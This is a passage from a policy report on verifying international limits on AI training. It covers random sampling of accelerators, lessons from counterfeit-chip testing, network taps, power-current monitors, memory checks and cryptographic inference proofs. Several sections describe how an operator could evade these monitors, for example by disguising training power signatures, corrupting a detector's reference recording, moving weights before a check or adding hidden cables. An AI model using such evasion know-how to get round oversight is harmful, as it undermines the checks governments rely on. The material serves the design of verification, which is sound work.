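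Treating missing records as failures removes the easiest excuse, but it would be harsh on an honest operator who lost one snapshot in 1,000. A yearly allowance for suspicious chips might be fairer. At a 1% error rate, an honest operator with 80 chips examined a year would have four or more flagged as suspicious less than 1% of the time, whereas the 14,300-chip run would produce about 12. Inspectors could forgive up to three unexplained chips a year, provided they investigated each one. The allowance should be based on joint tests and other operators' records, so that no operator can raise its own. Baker and colleagues would also allow partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter an operator from building a large violation out of many small ones.

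A dishonest inspector could also abuse false alarms by faking a mismatch to gain access to an operator's code or staff. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree on a budget for faults and investigate the inspector's equipment if it exceeds its share of that budget.

### How much certainty is enough

No sample can reduce the chance of cheating to zero, so governments have to decide how much risk they can accept. Panda and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, and note that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* warned that losing New START's inspections would increase mistrust and push military planners towards worst-case assumptions. On this view, governments should compare a 2.6% chance of cheating with the uncertainty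 they would face without inspections.

Daley shows how demands for certainty can sink an agreement. During the nuclear test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. The firmware flaw could cause a similar dispute over chips. If two people both start with a 10% estimate of the chance of cheating, one who puts the chance of a flaw at 5% would lower that estimate to 1.1% after a clean sample, while one who puts it at 50% would lower it to 5.5%. Satisfying the second person would require more intrusive checks, which would expose more secrets and give the inspected country new reasons to object.

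Other writers put more weight on the danger of missing a violation. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, hold that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its verification. Scher and colleagues think that satellites and other national intelligence would miss some dangerous violations. Small risks also add up across operators. If 50 independent operators each had a 2.6% chance of hiding a run after a clean inspection, the chance that at least one was hiding a run would be 73%.

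The more cautious writers don't expect proof either, which narrows the disagreement. Cankaya assumes that a government and all its companies may be cheating together, but doesn't aim for perfect security, because a cheat who wants to stay hidden has to evade detection every time. Daley writes, "We will not prove the negative", and asks instead for cheating to be detectable early enough for others to respond. He wants both sides to test inspection methods together before they negotiate, with agreed assumptions about the adversary and published ranges of uncertainty. Scientists spent two decades on such work for the nuclear test ban, which is far too slow for AI.

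The tolerable risk depends mainly on what one missed run could do. If it would put the cheat a few months ahead, a 2.6% chance of cheating seems acceptable for the sake of an agreement. If it could give one country lasting control over the others, 2.6% is too high, and adding a second method that fails for different reasons would help more than examining more chips. If whistleblowers had an independent 50% chance of exposing the run, their silence and a clean sample of 20 chips would together lower the chance of cheating to 1.3%. Examining every chip in the building, without the second method, could only lower it to 2.2%.

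## What sampling electronic parts for counterfeits has shown

Nobody has yet sampled accelerators for evidence of past training. The closest practical evidence on sampling chips from someone who may be lying comes from buyers of electronic parts, who have long sampled chips to catch counterfeits. Aircraft and weapons can stay in service for decades after manufacturers stop making some of the chips inside them, so repairers often have to buy old stock from brokers, and some of it is counterfeit.

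### The kinds of counterfeit

The US defence contract clause *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023) defines counterfeits broadly. A genuine chip is counterfeit if someone knowingly sells it as new after it has been used, or gives it a false serial number or date code. *SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022), a presentation on the main testing standard, lists seven kinds of counterfeit.

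| Kind | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip, often from scrapped equipment, sold as new |
| Remarked | A chip with a false part number, grade or date |
| Overproduced | A chip that a contract factory made without permission, beyond the number ordered |
| Out of specification | A chip that failed the manufacturer's tests |
| Cloned | An unauthorised copy of the design |
| Forged documents | A chip with false papers |
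| Tampered | A chip that someone altered to do something hidden or to fail |

The categories overlap, since a recycled chip usually needs new markings to pass as new. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) describes both recyclers and packaging plants as sources of raw material for counterfeits. One of its examples is a supposed AD826 amplifier that contained another company's product, apparently a factory reject.

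### How a buyer tests a lot

A lot is a batch of parts that should have the same origin. The buyer first looks for purchase records tracing the lot to the manufacturer, and may ask the manufacturer whether it ever made the part with the date code marked on it. If the records are missing or doubtful, the lot goes to a laboratory, which normally starts with the cheapest and easiest tests.

Technicians inspect the outside of every part for scratches, mismatched colours and blurred logos. They wipe some parts with solvents to see whether the markings or a false surface come off. X-rays show the size of the silicon and the layout of the wires inside the unopened package, and X-ray fluorescence identifies the metals in the connecting legs. Technicians then open a few parts with acid or a cutting tool to read the markings on the silicon, which destroys those parts. Electrical tests check whether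 the chip behaves as its data sheet says.

The *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for people who accredit laboratories, allows a laboratory to compare parts with a genuine sample, the data sheet, or both. If neither is available, the laboratory can check only whether the parts in the lot match each other, and a lot of identical counterfeits could pass that check.

### Acceptance sampling

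Buyers use acceptance sampling to decide how many parts to test. A sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains. The buyer tests n randomly chosen parts and accepts the lot if no more than c are bad. Plans for counterfeits set c to zero, so the buyer rejects the lot if any tested part is bad.

If a share x of a large lot is counterfeit and the tests always recognise a counterfeit, the chance of accepting the lot is (1 − x)^n, the same formula as for a sample of accelerators. A graph of the chance of acceptance against x is called the plan's operating characteristic curve. For a plan with n = 45 and c = 0, the chance is 100% for a genuine lot, 64% for a lot with 1% counterfeits, 40% at 2%, 10% at 5% and about 1% at 10%.

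The next table gives the opposite figure, the chance that the sample catches at least one counterfeit.

| Parts tested | 1% counterfeit | 5% counterfeit | 20% counterfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 11 | 10% | 43% | 91% |
| 45 | 36% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 230 | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To choose a row, the buyer sets the share of bad parts at which a lot should rarely pass. NIST calls this share the lot tolerance percent defective. A buyer who wants a 90% chance of rejecting a lot with 5% counterfeits needs to test 45 parts.

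Raising c makes a plan much more lenient. If the buyer tests 45 parts and allows one bad part, a lot with 5% counterfeits passes 33% of the time, compared with 10% if none are allowed. Allowing a few bad parts makes sense for ordinary defects, which even good factories produce, but a genuine lot should contain no counterfeits.

Accelerator inspections are an intermediate case because honest chips will sometimes have missing records. Under the yearly allowance suggested earlier, inspectors examine 80 chips and forgive up to three unexplained ones (n = 80, c = 3). A run on 14,300 chips would pass about 0.2% of the time if every examination worked, but about 17% of the time if inspectors missed the evidence in half of them. Inspectors who use an allowance therefore need a good estimate of q even more than those who don't.

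### How standards tie testing to risk

The engineering society SAE's standard AS5553, last revised in 2025, covers how equipment makers avoid, detect and dispose of counterfeits. SAE's AS6171 is for test laboratories. According to SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), it applies once a buyer has decided to use parts from a broker or with an unknown chain of custody. In April 2026, Das said a full update of AS6171 was in progress.

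AS6171 begins with a risk score. The buyer rates how likely the supplier is to send a counterfeit, how badly the product would work if the part failed, and how much harm the product's failure could do. The buyer then adjusts the score for the part's availability and any earlier problem reports. The adjusted score falls into one of five tiers, from very low to critical, and the tier determines how much testing the laboratory does. A laboratory that receives no risk score must apply at least the moderate tier. Azarian lists ten tests for complex chips in that tier, from a look at the whole lot to an electrical test at room temperature.

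The standard also includes a way to estimate how good a set of tests is. It lists 69 defects that may indicate counterfeiting, such as broken wires inside the package or traces of an old marking. A set's coverage is the average confidence of detecting the defects relevant to the type of part being tested. The target coverage for moderate risk is 65%.

A test plan's average detection rate can hide a defect that the plan usually misses. If a plan detects one defect 95% of the time and another 35% of the time, its average is 65%, but a counterfeiter who knows the plan will make parts with only the second defect. The standard therefore has laboratories report which defects their plan covers poorly or not at all. An accelerator inspectorate should likewise report which ways of hiding a run its plan covers poorly or not at all, since a single value of q could hide a method that almost always works.

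AS6171 has separate sampling tables for lots of more than 200 parts and for smaller lots, both with c = 0. When a laboratory decides a part is suspect, it stops testing the lot and notifies the customer, who can pay for a larger sample or a test of every part. Stopping is reasonable for a buyer who can reject the lot. An accelerator inspector has more reason to continue, because a single suspicious chip is only weak evidence of a large training run.

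### What US defence procurement requires

US defence contractors must buy parts from the original manufacturer or its authorised suppliers if the parts are in production or those sellers have them in stock. Otherwise they can buy from other suppliers they have vetted, but they become responsible for the parts' authenticity. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, in force since February 2026, keeps these rules. It also requires testing whenever a contractor cannot confirm that a part is new and has not been mixed with used or returned stock.

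Contractors covered by the clause on counterfeit detection must choose their tests based on the probability of receiving a counterfeit, the probability that the test will detect it, and the harm if it gets through. The first two resemble b and q in the formula for accelerators, and the third corresponds to the damage from a missed run. Contractors must report suspect parts to the government and to a shared industry database, and they may not return the parts to the seller or otherwise put them back in the supply chain until someone shows that they are authentic. An accelerator inspectorate should similarly keep custody of a suspicious chip, because an operator who got it back could alter the evidence.

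### The test purchases of 2011 and 2012

*DOD Supply Chain* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the best-documented test of this market. GAO, which investigates for Congress, set up a fictitious company with a website and invented employees. The company applied to join three internet platforms that sell military-grade parts. Two accepted it, and none of the three contacted its references.

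GAO received responses from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. For each part, it bought from the first of the lowest-priced vendors that gave enough information to complete the sale. It made 16 purchases from 13 vendors, all in China:

- Seven were of obsolete or rare parts.
- Five were of real parts with date codes later than the manufacturer's last production date.
- Four were of part numbers that had never existed.

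An independent laboratory tested the first 12 purchases and classed them all as suspect counterfeits. The other four needed no testing because no genuine version could exist. GAO warns that the sample can't show how common counterfeits are. Choosing rare parts and low prices probably made counterfeits more likely.

The results for the individual tests are more useful for designing an inspection.

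| Test | What it can reveal | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, mismatched colours, poor logos | 12 of 12 |
| Electron microscope | Sanding or grinding of the surface | 10 of 12 |
| Opening the package | Wrong or inconsistent silicon | 9 of 12 |
| X-ray fluorescence | Wrong metals in the legs | 6 of 12 |
| Ordinary solvents | Markings or coatings that come off | 4 of 6 |
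| Stronger solvent | Coatings that resist ordinary solvents | 3 of 4 |
| X-ray images | Silicon of different sizes | 3 of 12 |
| Measuring the package | Wrong dimensions | 1 of 12 |
| Soldering | Legs that do not solder properly | 1 of 12 |

Some expensive tests missed parts that careful visual inspection had already flagged. Opening the chip package to examine the silicon found nothing wrong with three purchases. One was a memory chip whose silicon was consistent with the genuine part, but someone had changed the date on the outside to 2007. The manufacturer had last shipped that chip in 2003, so asking the manufacturer was enough to expose the fraud.

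The perfect score for visual inspection is limited evidence of its accuracy. GAO reports no genuine parts among those tested, so the results do not show how often the laboratory would reject genuine ones. Only the five purchases with impossible dates were known to be fake before testing. Detecting all five is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

Better evidence would come from sending several laboratories the same mixture of genuine and counterfeit parts without telling them which were which. In 2022, Azarian, who chaired the committee responsible for AS6171, listed unbiased data on the effectiveness of tests among the field's needs. Years of commercial testing had not produced a reliable general value for what this report calls q.

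### Incident figures

ERAI, a company that collects reports of problem parts, received 748 reports in 2025. This was 29% fewer than the 1,055 in Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, the highest number since 2015. Most of the fall came from a single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in 2024. Without that batch, the fall would have been about 7%.

Semiconductor sales grew by about 26% in the same year, Akhoundov notes in *2025 Annual Report*. He suggests that reports did not rise with sales partly because much of the growth came from advanced AI components, which are harder to counterfeit. The figures can't confirm this, because they depend on what companies choose to report. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied 80% of the reports, and original component manufacturers only 4%.

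About 69% of the reported parts were suspected counterfeits. Of these, 24% had passed electrical testing and 12% had failed it, so two-thirds of those with a known result had passed. The true share could be higher, because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports. It could also be lower, because ERAI does not class a part as a suspected counterfeit if its only known fault is a failed electrical test. A chip that works may still be counterfeit. Switching on a server would have exposed the dummies in the Supermicro-linked case, but it would not expose a chip with altered firmware.

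Counterfeits also include parts still in production, which made up 36% of the reports in 2025. One manufacturer, Omnetics, found that distributors in China were offering more of its connectors than it had ever made.

### How mixed lots defeat a plan

Many tests assume that a lot is uniform. For example, a laboratory usually puts only two parts from a lot under an electron microscope. Two may be enough if all the parts have the same origin. But if 20% of the lot is counterfeit, a sample of two will include at least one counterfeit only 36% of the time, and if 5% is counterfeit, only 10% of the time.

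A seller can exploit this by mixing counterfeits with genuine parts. Suppose the seller has 100 counterfeits and the buyer tests 45 parts with perfect accuracy. The buyer will certainly reject the counterfeits if they are offered on their own, but will miss them all about 10% of the time in a lot of 2,000 parts and about 64% of the time in a lot of 10,000. The seller needs many genuine parts to do this, just as an operator needs a large facility for a forbidden run to use only a small share of its chips.

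The chance of finding counterfeits also depends on how they are spread through the lot. If a lot comes on ten reels and one holds all the counterfeits, a buyer who takes the whole sample from one random reel has only a 10% chance of finding any. Examining a single rack of accelerators works badly for the same reason.

Some of the sellers GAO bought from disguised mixed lots with matching labels. GAO had asked for new parts with a single date code, but several lots contained different versions of the silicon. One lot of memory chips had silicon from a competing manufacturer, with copyright dates of 1986 and 1992. In another case, the manufacturer told the laboratory that it was very unusual for one assembly lot to contain two versions of the silicon.

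Such inconsistencies can help the buyer choose which parts to examine. When some parts in a lot had odd markings on their sides, the laboratory opened five of them. As with missiles picked on suspicion, parts chosen this way can only supplement a random sample. Accelerator inspectors would have fewer such clues, because a chip used in a forbidden run looks the same as the chips around it.

A weak test on every part can also be more likely to find a counterfeit than a perfect test on a few. Suppose 50 parts in a lot of 1,000 are counterfeit. If technicians open five at random and the test never fails, they have a 23% chance of finding a counterfeit. If they instead inspect the whole lot with a visual check that detects only one counterfeit in twenty, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one. The second figure assumes that the check's failures are independent, which is doubtful if the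 same workshop made all 50.

### What carries over to accelerators

Running a simple test on every item and a thorough test on a sample should also work well in data-center inspections. At the example facility, inspectors could require all 100,800 chips to answer a signed challenge and then read the logs of 20. They should also check serial numbers with the manufacturer instead of relying on the operator's papers, since plausible documents prove little, as GAO's invented company shows.

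Inspectors could open a few of the sampled chips, as counterfeit testers do with other parts, but it would cost more. The earlier estimate of $120 billion to replace four million H100s implies about $30,000 each, so destroying all 20 sampled chips would cost about $600,000, and destroying three would cost about $90,000. Inspectors would have to read the logs before opening a chip, and would probably use destructive tests only when they saw signs of physical tampering.

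Tampering is also the problem the electronics industry can help with least so far. SAE International's *Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), the part of AS6171 that rates sets of tests, does not cover tampered parts. Azarian notes that a maliciously altered part can pass the usual factory tests. The update Das describes will add methods for tampered parts, but these methods will not have a long record of use.

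The biggest difference from counterfeit testing is that an accelerator used in a forbidden training run is a genuine chip, and only its records distinguish it from one that served customers. A counterfeit stays counterfeit, so a buyer can keep a doubtful part and test it again years later with better equipment. If an accelerator's records are gone, better equipment may not help.

The share of counterfeits in a lot is also fixed once the seller ships it, whereas a data-center operator can replace chips after learning which ones the inspector has selected. Counterfeiters do adapt between sales. Some now use coatings that ordinary solvents can't remove, so laboratories need a stronger solvent. An operator could likewise adapt between inspections.

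Inspectors could avoid one of the industry's failures by measuring their own accuracy before relying on it. A cooperating operator could stage a forbidden run, try to disguise it, and mix the chips involved with others, without telling the inspectors which were which. If inspectors found evidence on 30 out of 30 chips from the run, they could be 95% confident that q was above 90% for that disguise. They could estimate their false-positive rate from the other chips. They would need to repeat the trial for each new disguise.

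## Choosing between sampling chips and sampling records of their work

Sampling chips for evidence of past training relies on logs made by the chips themselves, and no accelerator on sale appears to make such logs. Much recent research therefore puts the recording equipment outside the chip. The inspector's devices record what a chip sends over the network, how much current it draws or what it holds in memory, and the inspector then samples those records at random. The sample-size formula still applies, with records in place of chips.

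### Recording network traffic

The most developed alternative to Shavit's scheme is Cankaya's design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, written for an agreement between rival states. It works like this:

1. The operator divides its servers into sealed-off groups, each of which can communicate with the outside only through monitored links. Inspectors fit each link with a network tap, a device that reads passing traffic.
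2. The tap hashes each batch of data without interpreting it and immediately sends the hashes to both sides over a split optical fibre. The operator keeps the traffic itself and recalculates the hashes, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The operator writes a manifest that matches hashes to work, for example by listing which ones cover the reply to a particular customer.
4. Days or months later, the inspector challenges a random selection of hashes. The operator loads the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers inside the data center, along with the settings needed to repeat the work.
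5. Each side's own computers check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the work and test whether the rules allowed it. A result leaves the building only if both sides' computers agree, and normally it reveals only that the challenged hashes passed.

The operator hands over every hash before learning which ones the inspector will challenge, so it can't adjust its records to suit the sample. Inspectors can also return to old hashes with better software.

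The taps do not cover the very fast links between chips in the same group, because monitoring so much traffic would be expensive and could slow the work. A hidden training run could therefore stay inside a group and send nothing past a tap. But the operator eventually has to move the finished weights out of the group, and no declared work would account for that traffic.

If each of the example facility's 1,400 racks sends out 10 gigabytes an hour, the facility sends out about 30 million gigabytes in 90 days. A model with a trillion weights is 2,000 gigabytes, or 0.007% of that total. If each hash covers the same amount of data, the inspector needs about 45,000 random challenges for a 95% chance of selecting part of the model. That is 500 a day, which is practical only because computers do the checking. Cankaya expects automated checks to screen millions of pieces of work a day. He would also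 compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time, since a hidden run leaves less capacity for other work.

This design's main attraction is that it works with existing hardware. New accelerators take years to develop, whereas Cankaya wants a system that governments could install in weeks or months from parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, he proposes, and ideally less than 1%. At the $30,000 a chip used earlier, the example facility's accelerators cost about $3 billion, so the limits would be about $300 million and $30 million.

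In Cankaya's design, each side also relies on its own computers and compares the results, so the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and Cankaya writes that they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The only parts of his design that both sides must be able to inspect are simple optical ones, such as the splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together.

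The design still needs people on site. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cables, any suspicious radio or sound signals, and everyone who enters and which devices they touch. Inspectors would examine random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals, and confirm who made each monitoring device. The design is a working draft, and he wants critics to look for weaknesses on paper before anyone tries to defeat a version in a laboratory.

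### Measuring supply current

An inspector can also measure the electric current a chip draws, using a sensor that the operator's software can't alter. Accelerators already report their own power use, but an operator could replay readings from permitted work while a hidden job ran.

Training produces a recognisable pattern in a chip's power draw. Each training step ends with an update to the weights, and the chip briefly draws less power because the update's speed depends mostly on memory speed. Chips used only for inference don't perform these updates.

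For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

They then tried four ways to disguise training. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. The hardest to catch mixed ordinary model use with brief updates to a small set of add-on weights. The software caught it between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time when they added a rule that checks for the dip in power during each update.

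The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If they slowed a large run by as much, the operator would need 19,900 to 46,600 chips, instead of 14,300, to finish in 90 days. An inspector sampling chips would then need only 5 to 14, instead of 20, for a 95% chance of including one used in the run.

This approach requires examples of the cheating that inspectors want to catch. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained software to recognize only declared work, which in the tests meant reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The software then flagged anything that looked different.

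He recorded 23.4 hours of current and tested five ways to hide training, such as alternating it with declared work or running both at once. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

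The weak point is the reference recording, from which the software learns what declared work looks like. If inspectors forget to record an idle chip, for example, the monitor can sound an alarm almost continuously whenever the chip is idle. The monitor is then useless, but the inspectors at least know something is wrong.

If the recording used to set the alarm threshold includes some training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The monitor then missed every window of a run that trained alongside declared work, and it raised no extra alarms. Inspectors would not have found the problem by running undisguised training as a test, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of that. They would therefore have to control what the chip runs while they make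 the recording. They could instead make it on their own chips, but only if the pattern matches closely enough from one chip to another.

Both studies tested a single H200. The type they tested is a plug-in card with its own power cable, so a sensor for the chips in the example facility's trays might need to be mounted differently. Kimpson's language model had 168 million weights, about a six-thousandth the size of a trillion-weight model, and he did not test an operator who studies the detector and then adjusts the disguise.

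The false-alarm rate would also have to fall. One alarm per 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but 100,800 chips at that rate would produce about 11,500 alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. A 90-day run leaves plenty of time to apply a stricter rule, such as ignoring any alarm that lasts less than an hour.

If inspectors fitted sensors to only 20 random chips, the operator would see them and train on the other chips. To prevent this, inspectors would have to fit every chip with an identical sealed box and keep secret which boxes were recording. In a chip inspection, the operator doesn't learn which chips are in the sample until the work is done. The taps also hide the sample until then, because they record everything before inspectors choose the sample.

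### Checking memory

Cankaya's design can also include memory checks, in which the chip has to supply a hash of its memory contents. The inspector can later require the operator to account for that hash, as with the hashes from a tap. This resembles Shavit's snapshots, except that the request comes from outside the chip instead of from its firmware.

The operator might move incriminating weights elsewhere before a sampled chip answers. A chip holding 28 gigabytes of a model's weights could send them to another chip in the same rack in about 0.03 seconds. Inspectors would therefore need to set a very short deadline and check all the chips in a group at the same time.

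A more forceful option is to wipe the memory by overwriting everything a group of chips holds. A hidden run then loses any progress that the operator has not saved elsewhere, and saving it elsewhere means sending it past a tap. Legitimate work also has to stop and reload, so the disruption depends on how often inspectors wipe the memory. Cankaya links to a first test of memory wiping by Amodo Design, the engineering company that hosted the chips for both current studies.

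### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptographic proofs could replace the sealed computers that rerun an operator's work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. For each reply, the operator can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that those weights generated the reply without revealing the weights.

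Anthropic's FlashProve needs about nine seconds on one H100 to produce such a proof for Meta's 400-billion-weight Llama 4 Maverick. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such proofs as infeasible for large models.

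Proving a reply with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, or 94 times as much when compared with a heavily loaded system, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

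Random sampling keeps the extra computing manageable. If the example facility only served models, proving every reply would take more than seven million extra chips. Proving one reply in 10,000 would increase the computing needed by less than 1%. If 1% of replies came from an unapproved model, about 300 random proofs would give a 95% chance of exposing it. The operator would have to commit to all the replies before the inspector chose which to test.

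A proof covers only one reply, so an operator could honestly prove every sampled reply and still train a forbidden model on chips that sent none. The inspector also needs a way to account for all the chips' time. The software is still new. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to establish its main security properties, but Pogorelec notes that they don't guarantee that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Anthropic calls the work intermediate progress and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Cankaya treats the proofs as a backup plan until they mature.

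### Whether to verify training at all

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about what to build first. Some wanted to concentrate on "inference-only verification", which checks that chips do nothing except run finished, approved models (running a finished model is called inference). Others also wanted to develop ways to verify that training stays within agreed limits.

Inference-only verification suits a complete pause in training. Any training is then a violation, so nobody has to count FLOP, judge transcripts or prove how large a run was. Inference-only verification also lets inspectors separate the hardware into small groups. Under the assumptions used for the example facility, a rack of 72 chips by itself would need 49 years to complete 10^26 FLOP. To train faster, the operator would have to connect many racks, and the traffic between them would pass through taps.

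The AI Futures Project's verification plan for its *AI 2040* scenario would start with inference-only checks and add verified training later. The second stage is necessary because, in the scenario, companies in several countries continue to develop more capable AI slowly and openly.

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most technical and political effort into the inference-only approach. She accepts that the approach has some use and that training is probably harder to verify. But being able to verify training would let some of it continue under an agreement. A government that can choose only between no training and unrestricted training may refuse to sign, or abandon a pause when it wants a better model.

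Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish using a model from training one. An operator could save an approved model's attempts at tasks and use them to train a different model somewhere else. Inspectors would have to examine what the attempts were for, which is harder than checking which model produced them and exposes more of the operator's business.

Another approach would begin by accounting for all of a company's computing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing goes to research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. He argues that nearly any restriction on AI research short of switching off the chips needs such reports, because a company could otherwise break the restriction on chips that nobody was effectively monitoring.

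*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how sampling records might work. Companies would log every job with its user, chip type and hours, and publish a report of the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would also describe about 30 projects drawn at random from those the company had classed as not improving AI capabilities, with projects that used more computing more likely to be drawn, in proportion to their use. A mislabelled project that used 10% of the computing in that class would have a 96% chance of appearing among the 30, but an auditor would still have to recognise that it was mislabelled.

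Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. With stronger auditing, they estimate that the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be good enough for a rule about what share of computing goes to research, but it is too large an error for a limit on individual training runs, because 6% of the example facility's chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven months.

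I would need evidence from a working system to settle which approach deserves priority, and nobody has one.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | Main burden | What the inspector sees | What it covers | A failure that could hide the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs on sampled chips | No chip on sale keeps them | About two hours a chip, plus reruns | Hashes and test results | Past training on listed chips | Broken firmware or stolen keys |
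| Network taps | Draft design | Up to 10% of hardware cost, plus guards | Hashes and test results | Traffic on tapped links | A link with no tap |
| Supply current | Tests on one GPU | A sensor on every chip, plus guards | Current readings | The kind of work a chip is doing | A corrupted reference |
| Memory checks | Early tests | Interruptions to work | Hashes | What memory holds at that moment | A way to fake or delay answers |
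| Cryptographic proofs | Open-source prototype | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of each proved reply | The proof, but not the weights | Proved replies | A flaw in the proof software |

None of these is ready to enforce a treaty. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on the technology as a small group. If governments agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). Better tools would let the data centers reopen.

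Taps look more promising than on-chip logs for a government that wants to start soon, because they don't depend on the next generation of accelerators. They also produce evidence about all work that crosses a link, whereas Shavit's snapshots show only what a chip held at a few random moments. But with taps, the operator has to accept permanent equipment and guards, and store or be able to recreate an enormous amount of traffic. Sampling chips needs inspectors on site for only a few days at a time.

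Both methods could expose confidential information. Hashes reveal almost nothing, but the sealed computers in Cankaya's design process customers' data and the operator's weights, so a flaw in them could be very damaging. Readings of electrical current seem less risky, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. An operator might reasonably insist that only alarms, not the readings, leave the building.

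Using both methods guards against a flaw that disables one of them. In the earlier example of a possible firmware flaw, a clean sample of chips lowered the estimated chance of cheating from 10% to only 2.6%. If taps also had a 24% chance of missing the run, independent of the chip sample, clean results from both would lower the estimate to 0.6%. The benefit would be smaller if the same bribed guard could defeat both methods. Neither method can find chips at a covert site.

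### What inspectors still have to check by hand

Inspectors who record chips' work from outside still need to sample the chips. A network tap misses traffic from a server connected by another route, and a current sensor can't measure a chip's power if the operator has moved the chip to a different power supply. Inspectors have to confirm that the listed chips are present, that the monitoring equipment is correctly installed and that nobody has tampered with either.

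These checks need no logs from the chips, so inspectors could do them with existing hardware. At each selected rack, they would read the chips' identities, follow every network cable to a tap, and look for extra cables, radio transmitters and unlisted storage. They would also check that each sensor surrounds all the supply wires it is meant to measure, and run a known training job to see whether it triggers an alarm.

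Random sampling works well if cheating requires changes to many racks. If each rack were its own monitored group, a fast run on 14,300 chips would need hidden links at 199 racks, and inspecting 20 racks at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those links. If all the racks were in one large group, the operator would need only one hidden cable to take the finished model out, and the same 20 inspections would have a 1.4% chance of finding it. Inspectors would have to check every cable that leaves such a group and keep monitoring those cables afterwards.
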